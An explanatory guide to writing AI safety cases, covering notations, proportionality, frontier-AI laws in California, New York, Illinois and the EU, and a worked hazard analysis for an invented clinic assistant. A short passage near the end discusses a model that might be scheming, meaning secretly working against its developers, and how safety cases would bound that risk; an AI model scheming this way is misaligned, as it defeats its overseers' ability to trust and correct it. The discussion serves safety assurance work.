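# Building AI safety cases in small, medium and large organisations

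## What a safety case is and who writes one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, usually before a decision that is hard to reverse, such as starting a reactor. Since 2024, AI developers, researchers and governments have been adapting the method to AI, from the most capable general-purpose models to individual products that run on them. A five-person supplier and a laboratory with thousands of staff can both use the method, because it specifies what the writer must show but not how to show it. Much of the practical difficulty arises because they will not be able to defend the same claims.

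### The parts, in one example

A *claim* is a statement about the system that can be true or false. The claim at the top of the case is the *main claim*, and all the others support it. *Evidence* is the record the writer cites, such as test results, incident logs, design documents and the judgement of named experts. The *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of lower claims, is enough to establish a claim. The *operating context* is the users, tasks, tools, permissions and surroundings for which the case holds.

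Take an invented example. A small company sells a housing association an AI assistant that reads tenants' repair requests and marks the urgent ones, and each marked request rings the duty officer's phone. The heart of the safety case might run to four sentences:

> At least 98 in 100 emergencies that tenants report through the website reach the duty officer within ten minutes. A report misses that limit only if the assistant does not mark it as an emergency or the officer does not pick up a marked report in time, and each happens at most once in 100 reports. The assistant marked all 300 emergencies in a test on past requests, and the phone log shows that officers picked up the last 300 marked requests within eight minutes. These claims apply only to requests in English and to the model version the company tested.

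The 98-in-100 figure is the main claim. The argument is the step that splits failure into two kinds and adds their rates. The test and the phone log are the evidence, and the last sentence gives the operating context.

The argument lets a reader find fault by raising questions that a bare report of 300 successes out of 300 would not have prompted. The reader can ask whether there are really only two ways to fail, since a web form that silently drops long messages would be a third. The reader can also ask why 98 in 100 is enough if the other two might be gas leaks. Perhaps the page shows the gas emergency number in large type, in which case that belongs in the safety case too.

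*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses slightly different names for much the same parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. It adds that the reader should presume the system is unsafe until the arguments show otherwise, and that the main claim must be about an outcome, not about the design or the procedure the developer followed. Its example is a model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free online account. The objective is that the model has a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The structure is the same as in the housing example, but no test can directly measure a rate of one in ten million, so the case depends almost entirely on the argument.

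### Two notations, and a plain table

Adelard, a British safety consultancy, developed a notation called Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), named after its three elements. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* allows the writer to omit the argument and link a claim directly to its support where the audience will find the step obvious.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early proposal to use CAE for AI, lists five standard moves for building an argument. The writer can make a vague claim precise (concretion), split it into parts (decomposition), let one thing stand in for another (substitution), compute a value from other values (calculation), or bring in evidence directly. The housing example splits failure in two, adds two rates, and uses past requests as a stand-in for future ones, though this last step is unstated. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024),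 which deals with whether a model could help with cyberattacks, relies mainly on decomposition and substitution. Substitution deserves a closer look than decomposition because the writer has to explain why the stand-in resembles the real thing.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety case as a diagram. It began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and its current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Claims are called "goals", arguments "strategies" and references to evidence "solutions", and each has its own shape. Arrows with solid heads show support, and arrows with hollow heads attach background information. The rules forbid loops, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly. In a draft, a hollow diamond under a goal is useful for showing that the writer has not yet supported it.

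GSN also has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. An assumption attached to a goal applies to everything beneath it. The standard's example is a strategy of eliminating every hazard, which works only on the assumption that someone has identified all the credible hazards.

Here is the housing case again, as a numbered table with both sets of names.

| No. | Content | In CAE | In GSN |
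|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 98 in 100 emergencies reported through the website reach the duty officer within ten minutes | Claim | Goal (rectangle) |
| 1a | A report fails only if the assistant misses it or the officer is late; the two rates add up to at most 2 in 100 | Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) |
| 1b | Requests in English; the tested version of the model | Part of the claim's text | Context |
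| 1c | No request gets lost before the assistant receives it | Assumption (a claim without support) | Assumption (oval with an A) |
| 1.1 | The assistant marks at least 99 in 100 emergencies | Claim | Goal |
| 1.1a | Results of the test on 300 past emergencies | Evidence | Solution (circle) |
| 1.2 | Officers pick up at least 99 in 100 marked requests within ten minutes | Claim | Goal |
| 1.2a | Phone log for the last 300 marked requests | Evidence | Solution |

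A table like this one is enough for a small organisation. Selviandro's *A Visual Notation for the Representation of Assurance Cases using SACM 2* accepts text, diagrams or a mixture. *Syntax in YAML*, a guide to one GSN tool, has the writer type the elements into a plain text file with prefixes such as G for a goal and Sn for a solution. Even in the nuclear industry, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, prescribes no format, though inspectors look for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence.

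Writing a safety case as continuous prose is riskier than drawing it as a diagram. In the 1990s, engineers who studied industrial safety cases written this way had to annotate and cross-reference them before they could find the argument. A tidy diagram can also mislead, because it looks finished. The GSN standard warns that using the notation does not make an argument true.

### Frameworks, system cards and checklists

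AI developers produce several other safety documents that outsiders can easily mistake for safety cases. One is the *safety framework*, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This is a company-wide policy on which dangers the company tests for and what protections it adds once a model reaches a given capability level. OpenAI (2026) has since added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

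A framework covers every model the company makes, while a safety case covers one system in one setting. A safety case can draw on the framework, for example by claiming that the model is below every threshold in it. But a company can follow its framework without explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release in the chosen way. Buhl and colleagues say a safety case must justify the thresholds by giving that explanation.

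A *system card* (or model card) is the report that a developer publishes alongside a model, with test results and a description of the safeguards. It may be the best evidence about the model for a company that builds on somebody else's, but it rarely contains an argument that covers that company's product. For example, a low score on a test of hacking ability is no evidence that the housing assistant will notice a gas leak.

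A *checklist* records that somebody carried out certain steps. The entry "Tested with hostile prompts: yes" is true even if the model failed on every prompt. It can still be evidence for a modest claim about procedure if the writer explains what the procedure contributes to safety.

### From reactors to AI models

*Some international perspectives on legislation for the management of human-induced safety risks* recounts that, after a major accident at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959 and the government set up a nuclear inspectorate. Legislation in 1965 then required the British nuclear industry to write safety cases for its designs. Elsewhere, regulators mostly continued to prescribe technical rules, and companies demonstrated safety by showing that they complied.

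Regulators moved away from prescriptive rules after major accidents. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the change through six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. The 1976 chemical accident at Seveso in Italy led to new law on major hazards. The 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people, led to a formal safety case requirement for the British offshore industry. Critics of prescriptive rules argued that a company could comply without understanding its own risks, and that fixed rules held back industries whose technology was changing quickly. Regulators therefore began to set goals and left companies to show that they had met them. Safety cases later spread to health software. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*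 describes how NHS Digital's standards call for clinical safety cases.

Sujan and colleagues also report the criticism that safety cases had themselves become box-ticking exercises and so contributed to accidents. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. An organisation that adopts the method is relying on engineers' experience and on the plausible idea that people reason better when they have to write their reasoning down.

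Detailed work on safety cases for advanced AI started in March 2024, when *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues) set out how a developer might argue that the chance of a catastrophe stays below some threshold, for example 0.1% over the period of use. The same year, the British government's AI Security Institute announced a programme of safety case sketches in *Safety cases at AISI*. It noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already written some form of safety case into their plans for more capable models, but judged that nobody could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those available then.

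The same caution appears in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI would like these documents to be safety cases, but describes that standard as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match.

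### Writer, reviewer, decision-maker

The organisation responsible for the risk writes the safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation wants the people with direct responsibility for safety to own it, which rules out handing the job to a consultant and filing the result. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, held that a safety case should assure the operators first and meet the regulator's needs second.

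Someone other than the writer then has to challenge the safety case. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a loop in which the writer sends the case to a red team, a group that looks for flaws in it. The red team either returns it with objections or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. At a large developer, the decision-maker might be the board. In a company of ten, an engineer might write the case, a colleague from another project or an outside adviser might challenge it, and the founder might decide. This is a weaker check, but it still means that someone other than the writer reviews the case before launch.

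### Three kinds of organisation

A writer's access to the model limits which claims they can test, while staff and money limit how much testing they can do. For example, Clymer and colleagues describe the inability argument, the argument that a system cannot cause the harm in question. To support it, testers must train the model further on tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones and show that it still fails. A rich company that can use a model only through a provider's interface may be unable to do this, while two engineers with a downloaded model can at least try.

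The largest group is companies that build on an *upstream model*, a model made by another organisation. The housing supplier is one of them. It can see the model's inputs and outputs, its own logs, its users, and whatever the provider publishes. It can change the instructions, the filters, the tools the model may use and the point at which a person steps in. It has no access to the training data and usually none to the model's internals. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the provider can update the model outside the system owner's control, so the owner cannot count on keeping the version it tested. A company that builds on an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, avoids this problem because it can keep one version for years. It can also train the model further, though it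 seldom knows everything that went into the original training.

Much of the writing on frontier AI safety cases does not cover these companies. Buhl and colleagues, for instance, explicitly exclude them from their definition of a frontier developer. But these companies have an advantage because they know who uses the product and for what, and can keep the operating context narrow.

A developer that trains its own models but has only a small safety team can use the parameters, training data and intermediate versions to run nearly any test it can think of, and it can retrain the model if the result is bad. However, the same three or four specialists may have to design and run the tests, write the safety case and answer objections to it, and few of them will be experts in biological weapons or computer intrusion. If the developer started from an open-weight model, it can also see only the training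 it did itself.

The frontier laboratories, a handful of companies that train the most capable models, have the fullest access, enough staff to have different people write and review a safety case, and the money to hire outside experts. But they have no narrow setting to assess, because they release general-purpose models to very large numbers of people for open-ended use and cannot inspect every product that customers build. They also encounter new capabilities first, before anyone has settled how to test for them.

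The categories describe a company's relation to a particular model, so one company can fall under two of them. For example, a firm might train its own small model to sort documents and rent a larger one to answer customers' questions. It has full access to the first model and very little to the second, so it should expect to write two rather different safety cases.

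## How much assurance is proportionate

Under the principle of proportionality, the more harm an AI system could do, the more detailed its safety case should be. Most systems could not do enough damage to justify a long case, but a few could do so much that a short one would be reckless. The potential harm depends on severity (how bad one failure could be), reach (how many people the system could affect) and reversibility (whether anyone can stop the harm and repair the damage). A missed gas leak is severe but affects one building. A faulty update to a phone keyboard affects millions of people, but the maker can withdraw it the same afternoon. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

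Lawmakers accept the principle. The opening findings of SB 53, California's law on the most capable ("frontier") models, call for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's legislature put the same words into its RAISE Act. In the European Union, developers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to comply with the EU AI Act. The Code's safety chapter (available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) ties the level of detail in a developer's documents to the size of the risk. Yet California and New York also base duties on a developer's revenue, which is a rival principle.

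### Harm or size

The argument for setting duties by size starts from fixed costs. Suppose a thorough safety case takes two people a year. That is a fifth of the staff at a company of ten, but one person in 2,500 at a company of 5,000. If every developer had to do this work, some small ones would give up, leaving the large ones with less competition. Other small developers might carry on and skip the safety work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the same danger among small organisations that adopt AI. It argues that most guidance is implicitly written for organisations with abundant resources, so small ones may either forgo AI or use it without adequate protection. California's legislature had a similar worry and wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

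Revenue is also easy to check, because an accountant can verify it. This matters under SB 53, which requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon requires expensive tests, and the law has to decide which developers must run those tests before there are any results.

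Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A team that gives its model away earns nothing from it, however many people download it. A laboratory funded by investors can train a very capable model before it sells anything. And because SB 53's threshold is based on revenue in the preceding calendar year, a fast-growing company can stay below it for months after its models have become widely used.

New York's legislature first chose a test that would have covered some of these developers. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original law defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed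 broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, and the amended text no longer mentions distilled models. A laboratory that has spent $200 million on training and sold nothing would therefore have been a large developer only under the original law.

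People who would scale assurance to an organisation's size can reasonably reply that small teams rarely have dangerous models, because capable models are expensive to train. The usual measure of capability is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations at tens of millions of euros. The American thresholds are ten times higher. Compute thresholds at these levels therefore exclude most small firms without using size as a criterion.

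That protection weakens with time. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. A small team can also acquire much of a large model's capability by distilling it, or by further training an open-weight model, without paying for the original training. California's legislature found that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law.

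A small organisation facing the fixed costs of a safety case can often reduce the possible harm instead of the scrutiny. CSET recommends that small organisations restrict which systems and data an AI tool can reach, limit the actions it can take, start with a pilot and expand in stages. Each step makes a shallower safety case sufficient. Developers can also share the cost of testing, and the Code encourages them to share evaluation methods and infrastructure.

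Small companies also do not always produce weaker documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. Nine of the policies, including the start-up Magic's but not the chipmaker NVIDIA's, define capability thresholds for adding protections. This is modest evidence, because writing down a threshold takes much less work than testing a model against it.

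An organisation's size is a poor basis for deciding how thoroughly to examine its own system. The organisation knows what the system does and who uses it, so it doesn't need size as a proxy for danger. A state can reasonably use size to decide who must file documents, because officials need a criterion they can check from outside.

### Where the law draws the line

The table covers the three American state laws on frontier models and the EU's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The thresholds and duties come from the legal texts: the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and, for the EU threshold, the European Commission's *Article 51*.

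| Law | Threshold | Documents required | Easier terms for smaller firms | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ training operations; full duties only if yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million | Transparency report and incident reports; large developers add a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Below $500 million: no framework or risk summaries | 1 January 2026 |
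| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California; large developers also file a disclosure statement every two years | Same as California; exemption for universities' academic research | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California; large developers also file a yearly disclosure statement and publish a yearly independent audit | Same as California | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
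| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Over 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission; no revenue test | Act: notice to the Commission, risk assessment, incident reports. Code: safety framework and Model Report | Code: less detail in the Model Report, possible exemption from some reporting | 2 August 2025; for models released earlier, 2 August 2027 |

DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives California's starting date, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives the EU's later deadline for older models. Developers of general-purpose models below the EU's systemic-risk threshold still have duties, though lighter ones. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

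The American laws require much less of developers below the $500 million line. A developer below it that trains a frontier model must publish its contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. It must report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and it must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It need not publish any assessment of that risk. New York's section on civil penalties for missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents applies only to large developers.

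None of the four rows requires a safety case. English health-care standards, by contrast, demand one even from small software suppliers.

The American laws require parts of a safety case. A large developer's framework must describe its capability thresholds, its protections and how it reviews both before release, and its transparency report must summarise its risk assessments and their results. These give a reader a policy and some evidence, but no law requires the developer to connect them by explaining why the results make the release safe enough. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent to the Illinois audit. But the auditor's task is to check whether the developer complied with the law's requirements, so a developer could pass with a weak safety argument or none.

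The EU Code comes much closer. Before putting a model on the market, a developer that has signed the Code sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also set out the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and how the developer decided to proceed. These are most of a safety case under other names: a main claim, an argument and a list of review triggers (changes that oblige the developer to look at the case again). The Code does not require the developer to link each claim to its own evidence, so a signatory could still submit prose in which the argument is hard to follow. And because the Code is voluntary, a developer can choose another way to comply with the Act.

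These thresholds will probably change. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) treat which companies SB 53 should cover as one of the design choices California still faces. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new Act, and the chairs of the safety chapter have urged it to consider doing so. A company that bases the depth of its safety case on today's thresholds might have to start again when they change, even if its system stays the same.

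### Choosing a short, standard or full case

A simple rule is to base the level of assurance on an estimate of how much serious harm could build up before the organisation noticed and stopped it. This estimate combines severity, reach and reversibility. If the organisation cannot stop the system, it has to count the harm over the system's whole useful life.

| Depth | Choose it when | What it contains | Who challenges it |
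|---|---|---|---|
| Short | There is no credible path to serious or lasting harm | One or two pages with the main claim, the operating context, the worst credible harm and the reasons it stays minor | A colleague |
| Standard | The system could kill or badly injure someone, cost someone a home, job, savings or liberty, or do many people a smaller harm that nobody can undo | A hazard log (a running record of what could go wrong and who is dealing with it), numbered claims with evidence for each, and measurements from real use | Someone outside the project |
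| Full | The system could contribute to a disaster; the American laws use more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Everything in a standard case, plus outside testing, explicit safety margins and a dissent report (a written attack on the case) with the authors' answers | An independent team, before the people accountable decide |

A harm is credible if the team can describe a path to it and has no evidence that rules out any step. The team should estimate the harm before allowing for filters, trained refusals or human checks, because the safety case has to show whether those work. The team can allow for hard limits that a reviewer can confirm in minutes, such as having no network connection. A company that builds on an upstream model counts only the harm that its own product adds, since anyone could cause the rest by using the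 model directly from its provider.

The assistant that sorts a housing association's repair requests needs a standard case. If a bad update made it miss every emergency, tenants reported five a day, and angry phone calls exposed the fault within two days, it would miss ten emergencies. If one of them were a gas leak, somebody could die. Fifty deaths are not credible, though, and the company can switch the assistant off and have people read the requests.

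The rule does not depend on staff numbers or revenue. An organisation that lacks the resources to build a safety case of the required depth has to narrow the system's operating context until a shallower case is enough, or not release the system.

This is hard on a team of two that wants to publish a powerful open-weight model. Suppose they train an existing open-weight model further on laboratory methods in biology and plan to post the result for anyone to download. They would probably have no legal duty to show that it is safe. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power, and two people adjusting an existing model will use far less. In the EU, people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even if a donor lent the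 team enough computers to train a model from scratch with more than 10²⁶ operations, the American laws would not require them to assess whether it was dangerous.

The pair need a full case under the rule. Expert-level help with a biological weapon could lead to far more than 50 deaths, and the pair have no evidence yet that their model cannot provide such help. Users can remove the model's refusals with further training, and the pair can never take the model back.

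There is some truth in the objection that two people cannot write a full case, so the rule in effect reserves powerful open-weight models for rich companies. But the pair have options. They can leave out the most dangerous training material and have outside specialists test what remains. They can try to show that the model adds nothing to what people can already download, a comparison the EU Code also allows. Or they can keep the parameters private at first and give a few vetted users access through a server. That would still require a full case, but the case would cover only a few known people and a model the pair can switch off.

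If none of this works, they should not publish the parameters. Some harmless models will be released late or never, which will be a real loss for researchers who rely on open models. But publishing is hard to reverse, and otherwise the developers with the fewest resources would be doing it with the weakest evidence.

A very large firm needs only a short safety case for a spell-checker, even if it must write a full one for its frontier model. Suppose 100 million people use the spell-checker, and a bad update marks correct words as wrong. If each person loses ten seconds, the total is more than thirty years of human time, but nobody suffers serious or lasting harm. Each user can see the suggestion and ignore it, and the firm can reverse the update within a day. If firms had to add up every small annoyance when deciding how much assurance to provide, any popular product would need a thorough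 safety case.

The answer changes if the product does more than its name suggests. A version that silently corrects the names of medicines in patients' records could cause a fatal overdose. The firm would need at least a standard case for it, though switching off automatic correction in those fields would be better. A version that sends everything people type to the firm's servers and stores it could expose millions of private letters, and nobody can undo a leak. It would also need at least a standard case, mostly about how the firm handles data.

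## Defining the system, its hazards and the main claim

Once an organisation knows how detailed its safety case must be, it defines the system's boundary and operating context, lists and rates the hazards, decides how much risk is acceptable, and only then writes the main claim. A team that writes the main claim first will be tempted to choose one that its existing tests already support.

An invented company of six people sells clinics an assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages. The assistant uses a hosted model, meaning that an upstream provider runs it on its own computers and the company sends it text over the internet. When a patient writes, the company's software fetches the patient's list of medicines and allergies and sends it to the model with the message. The model returns a draft reply, which a clinician edits, approves or discards. Two clinics have agreed to a pilot.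 A bad reply could kill someone, so the company needs a standard case.

### The boundary

The system boundary separates the parts whose behaviour the safety case must explain from the surroundings it takes as given. A boundary around the model alone is too narrow, because failures can also start in the software or with the people using it. The software might fetch the wrong patient's record, and even a flawless model would then write advice for the wrong patient. A clinician who has approved 200 good drafts in a row might skim the next one. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) compares trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

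Clymer and colleagues recommend that a developer first examine each subsystem for ways it could cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, and then look for ways the subsystems could cause one together. The skimming clinician is a problem of the second kind, because a model that is usually right makes a normally careful clinician less careful.

The company could also draw the boundary too wide, around everything the clinics do for their patients. The safety case would then have to cover staffing, prescribing and night-time care, none of which the company can measure or change. The company would have no evidence for most of its claims, and a reviewer would struggle to find the ones about the assistant.

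A sensible boundary for this product includes every step from when a message arrives to when the patient reads the reply. This covers the company's software, the model, the approval screen and how clinicians use it. The company writes down anything else the safety case relies on as an assumption, and names a person who would notice if it stopped being true. For example, the company assumes that the clinics' lists of medicines are up to date, and each clinic's manager agrees to check this.

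### The operating context

*Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* explains the value of a stated context with the example of a metal rod. Engineers rate a rod for a certain load, over a certain time, within a range of temperatures. The same rod can pass for one use and fail for another. The essay complains that safety audits of machine learning systems check many known kinds of failure but have no predefined standard of this sort. The complaint is fair for a general-purpose chatbot. A company with one narrow product, however, can write much of the standard itself:

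> The safety case covers version 1.4 of the assistant, used with the version of the hosted model that the company tested. The patients are adults at the two pilot clinics who write in English. Doctors and nurses review the drafts, each reading no more than 40 in a session. The assistant can read the message, the list of medicines and the allergies. It cannot send a reply, book an appointment or change a record.

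The limit of 40 drafts is there because tired people skim. The context can exclude a situation only if something in the real world prevents it. The company can exclude children by having the software check the date of birth and withhold the draft. Writing "non-urgent messages only" in the safety case does not exclude emergencies, because patients will not have read it.

### Listing and rating the hazards

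A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that could lead to harm. In the clinic, a reply that gives the wrong dose is a hazard, the overdose is the harm, and the model confusing two lines in a list of medicines is one possible cause. Keeping the three apart helps because a hazard can have several causes, each needing its own remedy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) follows an international standard in defining risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

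To find hazards, the team can go through the system step by step and ask what would happen if the output of each step were wrong, late, missing or sent to the wrong person. A clinician should take part, since engineers will not know which mistakes are dangerous. Four of the hazards they might find are:

| No. | Hazard | A possible cause | Worst credible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | The reply gives the wrong medicine or dose | The model confuses two entries in the list of medicines | Fatal overdose |
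| H2 | The reply fails to send a patient with emergency symptoms for urgent help | The patient mentions chest pain at the end of a message about something else | Death from a heart attack |
| H3 | The reply contains another patient's information | The software fetches the wrong record | Lasting exposure of a private diagnosis |
| H4 | No clinician reads the message in time | The hosted model is down, and the message waits for a draft | Death from an untreated infection |

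A test that grades drafts would never reveal H4, because there would be no draft to grade.

The hazard list can also grow too long. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the word "safety" has spread to milder harms and to new kinds of harm. If the clinic company logs every curt or clumsy draft as a hazard, the hazards that could kill someone become harder to find, so those drafts belong in the ordinary bug list.

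Next the team rates each hazard for severity and likelihood. The company might call a hazard *grave* if it could cause death or permanent injury, *serious* if it could cause harm that needs treatment or is irreversible, and *minor* otherwise. It might call a hazard *frequent* if it arises in more than 1 in 1,000 messages, *rare* if it arises in fewer than 1 in 10,000, and *occasional* in between. The first ratings will be guesses, so the team should record its reasons for them. It should also not lower the severity of H1 on the grounds that the clinician will catch the error. A clinician's check makes a wrong dose less likely to reach the patient, but the dose is just as dangerous if it does.

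Safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they settle for reducing it, as Feakins and colleagues explain. The company can remove one cause of H1 by having the software leave every dose blank for the clinician to fill in. It cannot eliminate H2, because patients will go on mentioning symptoms in unexpected places. Here is the row for H2 in the hazard log, turned on its side to fit the page:

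| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H2: the reply fails to send a patient with emergency symptoms for urgent help |
| Causes | Symptom buried in a long message; unusual wording; clinician reads only the draft |
| Severity | Grave |
| Likelihood before measures | Frequent. Clinic staff think 1 message in 200 mentions such a symptom, and nobody yet knows how many the model would miss |
| Measures | Software puts messages with warning phrases at the top of the queue, without a draft; the screen shows the whole message above the draft; every reply says when to call an ambulance |
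| Likelihood after measures | Occasional (provisional, until the company has tested the measures) |
| What remains | A patient describes a symptom in words the software does not recognise, and the clinician overlooks it |
| Responsible | The company's lead engineer for the measures; each clinic's medical lead for accepting the residual risk |
| Status | Open |

### Acceptable risk and the main claim

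Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the measures are in place. The company should not decide alone how much is acceptable, because the patients bear it. Feakins and colleagues want regulators, users and developers to take part in the decision, with a named "risk owner" who either accepts the remaining risk or pays to reduce it. Suppose the two clinics review messages from before they had the assistant and find that about 2 in 1,000 went dangerously wrong. They and the company might set the limit at half that rate.

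British safety regulation rests on the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Even after the assistant meets the limit, the owner should keep reducing risk until doing more would take money, time or effort grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, if the engineers could catch more errors by spending an afternoon on the approval screen, they should do so.

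ALARP gives less guidance when the possible harm is the end of humanity. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of this harm appears to be infinite, so even a negligible probability would dominate the assessment, and they offer ALARP as a way to ease the problem. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss, so in practice somebody has to choose a maximum probability. That choice determines how much the rest of the safety case must prove. Greenblatt (2025), in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*, considers a limit of 0.25% and a model that might be scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. Even if very favourable evidence brought the probability of scheming down to 3%, the developer would need further arguments or safeguards that cut the odds of disaster by a factor of 13, which Greenblatt thinks would be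 quite difficult.

The clinic company can now write its main claim:

> Each quarter, at most 1 in 1,000 messages that the clinics handle with the assistant in the stated context ends in a dangerous failure. A dangerous failure means the patient receives advice that could cause serious harm if followed, receives no warning to seek urgent help when the symptoms call for one, receives another patient's information, or waits more than one working day for a clinician to read the message. Two clinicians from outside the project judge doubtful cases.

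If the clinics handle 6,000 messages a quarter, seven dangerous failures would refute this claim, whereas no particular event could refute "the assistant safely supports clinicians". The claim is based on messages because a count of replies would leave out patients who never got one. It also covers dangerous advice that harmed nobody, since a pharmacist might happen to spot a wrong dose. Someone still has to review the replies that patients receive, because otherwise nobody would find the failures and the claim would go unrefuted even if it were false.

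### What a clean test supports

Suppose the company runs the assistant on a set of old messages and finds no dangerous drafts. People often use a result like this to support four claims of very different strength.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| "We saw no failure" | An honest record of what the testers ran, who checked the output and what they would have counted as a failure |
| "The system passed this test" | All of that, plus a pass mark fixed in advance, a named version of the system and a report of every run, including failed ones |
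| "It will behave this way in use" | Enough test cases to limit the likely failure rate, and reasons to think that the messages, the clinicians and the model will be much the same in use as in the test |
| "It cannot fail" | A proof or a hard limit in the design that rules the failure out, along with the assumptions behind it |

"We saw no failure" can be true of a test with only three messages, or of one whose checker wasn't paying attention. "The system passed this test" is more informative, but its value depends on how the developer used the test. *nostalgebraist's shortform* makes this point about the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which describes running the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training and using the results to guide the training. If the developer keeps training until most tests pass and then releases the model, the released model is bound to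 pass, so the result is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. The clinic company would make the same mistake if it rewrote its instructions to the model until the model handled every test message correctly, and then cited those messages as evidence. It needs a second set of messages that nobody used while building the product.

A safety case needs a separate argument that test results will hold in real use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) breaks this argument into parts for a model trained through debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge rewards the winner. The sketch depends on four claims: the model has become good at the debate game, a model that is good at the game is mostly honest, the model will not become much less honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. A test of debating skill directly supports only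 the first claim. The clinic company needs a similar argument, because clinicians who know they are being watched in a test may read drafts more carefully than they would on a busy day.

No number of clean test results can show that a system cannot fail. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A model that fails a task might still succeed with better instructions or more attempts. The clinic company can still claim that one failure is impossible. The assistant cannot send a reply by itself, provided that its account has no permission to send and nobody changes the settings. This claim rests on the software's design, which a reviewer can inspect.

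### When hazard analysis should start

The clinic company analyses its hazards before it tests anything. Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier AI developers mostly skip this work and begin their safety cases at deployment, with a finished model. The developers then present the model as safe because they cannot find a problem with it. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of careful decisions throughout its design. Engineers also run tests before release, such as firing birds at engines, but the tests are one part of the argument.

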